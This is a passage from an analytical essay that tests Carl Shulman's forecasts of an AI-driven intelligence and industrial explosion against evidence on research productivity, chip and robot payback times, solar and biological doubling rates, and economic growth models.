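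Tadepalli turns the worry about talent into a test. Simple headcounts imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and he finds this absurd. In his model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It must get more done per chip on the tasks it can already do, and it must take over a growing share of the remaining tasks. He estimates the second from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

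Progress has to score above one on both counts to beat the rising difficulty of research. His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over new tasks and 1.07 for doing more per chip. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both scores exceeded one in 49 percent of his simulations, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. Although the model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments, output per chip, which Shulman's growing workforce depends on, was still the weak point in 80 percent of simulations.

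### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Shulman places the start of an intelligence explosion at the point where AI raises the output of AI researchers by 50 to 100 percent. The 30 percent figure helps explain why that threshold might matter. Suppose human and AI effort simply add together and the number of people stays the same. With a 50 percent boost, AI supplies a third of the total effort. Doubling the AI part then raises the total by a third, just enough to cover a 30 percent rise in difficulty. If the boost were below about 43 percent, doubling the AI part would not be enough.

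People who use AI often report gains of that size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and one in which Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 times. Such answers are a poor guide to actual gains. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found the company's staff survey to be of little use as evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility, which Shulman raises too, that research could accelerate well before AI automated all of it.

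Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure anyway, as a generous upper limit. They calculated that AI progress would accelerate on its own only if research productivity rose by 15 percent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so even a fourfold increase in productivity works out to only about 9 percent per point. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loop between AI and AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was probably getting stronger.

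Company records don't depend on how productive people feel, but most of them measure activity rather than progress. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures how much faster the models improved. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Even if AI had doubled the pace of research at one company, which would reach Shulman's marker, the feedback loop might still be too weak to sustain itself, because AI can speed up research a great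 deal without each gain leading to a larger one.

The share of research that AI carries out would be a more useful record. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each, but published only the totals, so outsiders can't see what the kinds are. A share of one third would reach Shulman's marker if AI simply did work that people would otherwise have done. The effect could be larger if AI also did work that nobody would otherwise have done, or smaller if supervising AI took up much of the time saved.

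AI still looks weakest at invention. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave models a research problem without internet access, the best runs combined ideas close to those in published work, and none produced a fundamentally new method. In July 2026, researchers tested AI agents and had experts review the results. They found early signs that the agents could handle the engineering but had trouble with other essential parts of research. A second model failed in the same ways. A few trials can't show how often a large workforce would make a discovery, and Shulman expects early AI researchers to succeed partly by making a huge number of attempts.

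AI could therefore be speeding up the parts of research where results are easy to check, while people still come up with most new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary burst of growth. If a program already reaches half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance, for example, no number of AI engineers can make it more than twice as fast. Once AI has used up such gains, progress slows to the pace of whatever AI can't yet improve.

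## Evidence from industry, biology and growth models on how fast the economy would double

Better software gets more work out of existing chips, but an economy that doubles in months also has to make chips, robots and power plants at that pace. Shulman estimates the pace from payback time, which is how long a machine must work to produce as much value, or energy, as went into making it.

### How soon a chip earns back its price

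An H100 costs about $30,000. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would earn its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous running. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that rapid expansion would cost more than this suggests, because chipmakers normally spread the cost of a factory over many years. TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover the cost of that plant and equipment in a single year, it would need $170 billion of revenue, about 2.4 times as much. Raising the whole price of an H100 by that factor gives about $73,000, which the chip would earn in a month. The real increase would be smaller, since TSMC receives only part of what Nvidia charges.

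But in an economy that doubles in months, factories would have to recover their cost in less than a year. If TSMC had to recover that cost in three months, prices would rise nearly sevenfold, and the chip, earning $100 an hour, would take almost three months to pay for itself. Chip production could then pay for its own doubling about every three months, but not every month.

The $100 wage is a bigger problem because it would fall as AI workers multiplied. At $1 an hour, the same chip doing the same work would take almost three and a half years to earn $30,000. Financial payback is therefore a good guide to how eagerly investors would buy the first chips, but not to how fast factories could make more. Shulman told Patel that the financial and physical returns would diverge, and that he was using the financial return as a step toward the physical one.

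### People as the first hands, then robots

Manufacturers make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, so Shulman expects people to do the physical work at first. A worker would wear a headset linked to a phone, and an expert AI would watch through the camera and explain what to do next. Even in a factory, he told Patel, people spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. If AI made those decisions, a rich country could increase its manual labor about tenfold by moving office workers into physical jobs.

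Those workers would then convert car factories to make robots. The industry produces more than 60 million cars a year, and Shulman estimates that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-size robots. At 1.5 metric tons per car, that is 90 kilograms per robot, which is consistent with a human-size machine. But the industry earns about $2 trillion a year, or $2,000 for each of those robots, while a good industrial robot costs about $50,000. Although Shulman expects AI to remove most of the wage bill, the 25-fold gap suggests that a kilogram of robot also takes much finer work than a kilogram of car.

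Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, identified the parts most likely to run short. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world's entire supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière estimated that if demand surged at the end of 2027, output could reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, or perhaps 5 to 10 million. Ten million is a hundredth of Shulman's billion. But they assumed ordinary human engineers and managers and left out robots that build robots, so their estimate is a better guide to the first few years than to later ones.

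Shulman cites American industry in the Second World War as a precedent for the conversion. According to Denain and Rivière, after mobilization US fighter production grew 2.8-fold per year and tank production about 4.5-fold, which means doubling times of about eight months and under six months respectively. Factories did this by giving up other products, so the precedent supports a fast conversion but is weak evidence about how fast a whole industrial system can copy itself.

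To estimate how fast robots could be copied, Shulman starts with a $50,000 robot that works around the clock as well as the best factory workers. It might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year and pay for itself within months. A company that wanted to double its factories every year could not spread their cost over ten years, so the capital cost of each robot would rise about tenfold. He expects mass production, better designs and the removal of human wages to cut the cost of a robot to perhaps $5,000, which would cancel the increase. The number of robots would then double in less than a year at first, and later in a few months. The tenfold rise in capital cost follows from the accounting, but the saving that offsets it is a guess, and the value of the robot's work still depends on human wages.

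### Solar panels and living things

We can estimate the doubling time from energy use without relying on wages. Shulman told 80,000 Hours about studies finding that the leading solar cells return the energy spent on making them in under a year, and that some thin-film cells in equatorial deserts do so in about two-thirds of a year. Those studies spread the energy used to build a panel factory over all the panels it will ever make, so payback would take longer during a rapid expansion.

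He gets from eight months to a doubling time of about one month by assuming roughly another tenfold improvement. He considers this a modest extension of past progress, because commercial panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and cost about $1 now. But a tenth of eight months is 24 days, which leaves less than a week to recover the energy that goes into new factories. The price history is also only loosely relevant, because a panel can become cheaper without taking less energy to make. The one-month figure is a forecast about technology that nobody has built, unlike the eight-month figure, which comes from studies of existing panels.

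Living things show that solar-powered machinery can copy itself much faster. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in 12 to 24 hours in ideal conditions, and duckweed in a couple of days. Fruit flies, which have brains as well as bodies, can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks.

Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms tend to reproduce more slowly, and that human populations grow by at most about 4 percent a year, so an economy that makes computer chips might also grow slowly. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to food and learning. A wild chicken spends most of its energy finding more food, while a farm chicken with unlimited feed takes only six weeks to grow far bigger than a wild adult. Children also need years of education, which a copied AI does not.

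This explains why people reproduce slowly, but it doesn't show how fast factories could reproduce. A chicken makes all its own parts, while an industrial economy needs a separate supplier for nearly every part it uses. Shulman himself points out that brains grow with random connections, so nobody could copy an AI into one as they would into a chip. Biology shows that no physical law prevents doubling in days, but nobody knows how to make machines of steel and silicon double that fast.

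### What industrial accounts imply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) used US government accounts of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He added the robots and computers that would replace workers, then calculated that the industries' output would double about once a year if they put all of it into expanding and had no other new technology.

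His technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), allows for poorer ores, a costlier energy supply and construction delays. With these included, output doubles in about 14 months if factories run at the level they could sustain in an emergency, and in 9 months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes roughly 1.2 to 2.2 years. These estimates are a much better basis for a doubling time than payback at today's wages, and they put it near the slow end of Shulman's expected range.

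To double every three months instead of every year, industry would need to produce the same output with about a quarter of the capital. Some of the savings would come from not having workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* points out that a mining company without workers needs no management offices, driver's cabs or payroll systems. The rest would have to come from inventions, which Shulman expects and Binder deliberately left out.

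The yearly rate also applies only after the economy has shifted toward mining and heavy industry. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

The speed of growth matters a great deal because the expansion would involve so few doublings. Shulman treats a million watts per person as a plausible ceiling, which is about 800 times what people use now, or just under ten doublings. The economy would reach that ceiling in less than a year if it doubled every month, but would take nearly a decade if it doubled every year.

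### Why growth models speed up

In a standard growth model, output depends on labor and capital, and labor grows slowly. As companies add machines to the same workforce, each new machine contributes less, until another one is not worth buying. If companies can manufacture AI workers too, they can double labor and capital together and get twice the output, so growth depends mainly on how much of that output they reinvest.

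Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated what it would take for this to produce growth of 30 percent a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, they estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000, not counting a robot body. In a model with no technological progress, an economy would reach the threshold by saving 20 percent of its income. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computing, the economy would have to save everything it produced, so explosive growth would probably not happen until chips became cheaper. Growth of 30 percent a year doubles the economy about every two years and eight months, which is much slower than Shulman forecasts.

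Research would add to this. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that doubling research effort yields about 0.32 doublings of productivity, a much lower return than in computer chips. Even so, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling everything except technology raises output by a factor of at least 1.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes such projections for using models in which capital never has diminishing returns. That criticism is fair for the simplest models, but the factor of 1.6 allows for some diminishing returns. Growth would not keep accelerating if land, energy or something else in fixed supply kept the factor below 1.6.

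AI has a further source of increasing returns, which Epoch AI calls "train once, deploy many." With twice as many chips, a developer can run more copies and also train a better model, which gets more work out of each chip. Epoch AI writes output as *I* × *T*^*c*, where *I* is the computing used to run AI, *T* is the computing used to train it, and *c* is how much training can substitute for running. Its earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, so doubling both *I* and *T* would quadruple output.

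In practice, developers can trade off training a model against running it only within a few factors of ten, and the calculation ignores how extra output would affect prices. Because the calculation measures what AI models produce, such as lines of code, it supports Shulman's early software stage more directly than the later doubling of factories.

### Economists' objections

Most economists think AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth. Erdil and Besiroglu, in a review that Open Philanthropy funded and Shulman advised on, put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that several economists who rejected explosive growth were picturing AI that would still fail at many jobs, and that some of them changed their minds considerably when they considered AI that wouldn't fail at those jobs.

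Shulman considers the Baumol effect the most important objection. When one industry becomes far more productive, its goods get cheap and people spend a larger share of their income on everything else. Farming was once most of the economy and is now a small part, so doubling farm output today would hardly affect total growth. Similarly, if AI made half of all goods nearly free, growth would come to depend on the other half.

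Shulman replies that mechanizing farming and industry still made people hundreds of times richer. He also doubts that AI would leave any large sector untouched. By assumption, AI could do management and marketing, because people can. Some parents might insist on a human nanny, but if they earned the same as the nanny, they would have to work about as many hours for someone else as the nanny worked for them.

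Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the size of the effect, assuming unlimited AI labor on the tasks AI can do and all other resources moved to the tasks it can't. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, rather than between researchers and chips as before.

| Share of tasks AI cannot do | Rise in output at elasticity 0 | At elasticity 1/3 | At elasticity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
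| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold |

They cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the US. At those values, the Baumol effect prevents a large rise in output only if a large share of tasks remains unautomated, though it could still slow the rise. A hundredfold increase that took more than about 18 years would average less than 30 percent a year.

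The economists Jones and Tonetti find that growth accelerates slowly because the tasks left to people hold output back, even as capital takes over most tasks and improves rapidly. They call the results very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation. Their result is largely compatible with Shulman's because it describes an earlier period, before people stop limiting output and his fast doublings begin. If the last few tasks take decades to automate, that earlier period could make up most of the transition to an AI workforce.

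Chip factories could also be a bottleneck because they take years to build. Shulman says chipmakers expand slowly because a factory without customers is a disaster and because new engineers take time to train. In 2023 TSMC expected AI chips to rise from 6 percent of its revenue only into the teens over five years. Guaranteed demand and expert AI guidance would remove both obstacles. But the precedents he offers are companies that grew 30 to 50 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a reader suggested that chipmaking might become the main limit after a few doublings. Binder doubted it because chips are a small share of the capital required, but he had not studied the industry in detail and conceded that his broad categories might hide a bottleneck.

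Governments could also slow growth deliberately. Shulman hopes they will avoid the maximum speed, but he doubts they would give up the growth. Countries that restricted nuclear power missed out only on somewhat cheaper electricity, while a country that refused an automated economy could fall far behind in income and weapons. A single willing country, such as the United Arab Emirates, could host the factories and tempt others to follow. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They compare it to England's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded for decades until Parliament repealed it in the 1840s.

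Advanced chips are easier to control than spinning machines were. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that can print the most powerful chips, so a few governments acting together could delay a haven's first factories. They would have to keep acting together until the haven had its own suppliers, which is why Shulman thinks a real slowdown needs agreement among the great powers.

Some processes, such as cooling metal or a nine-month pregnancy, take the same time no matter how many workers there are. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that such delays could matter, but he had found no good example in industry. He expects researchers to run many experiments side by side and to replace others with simulations. Construction looks like a better example than he allows. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* treats as about the best current practice.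 If the economy doubled every month, a factory that took six months to build would open in an economy 64 times as large as when work began. Monthly doubling therefore requires much faster construction as well as more robots.

### Growth and robots in 2026

Economic growth has not accelerated so far. In August 2026 Binder wrote that physical output still took a few decades to double. Two years earlier, Wiblin had told Shulman that growth rates had been flat or falling for about 50 years, even as computers improved.

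Robots are also still few. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which factories do use for work, was about 570,000 and was doubling only every eight years.

None of this tests Shulman's claims about full automation. AI can't yet do most jobs, and in the models above, growth stays modest while people remain necessary for many tasks. Slow growth would count against them if it lasted for years after AI could do nearly every job and cheap robots were available.

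Shulman suggests looking for earlier signs in how much the computer industry's revenue grows as computing power increases. He told 80,000 Hours that each doubling of the world's computing power has so far brought roughly a fifth of a doubling in revenue, because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. As AI takes over more tasks, he expects each doubling of computing power to bring at least one doubling in revenue.
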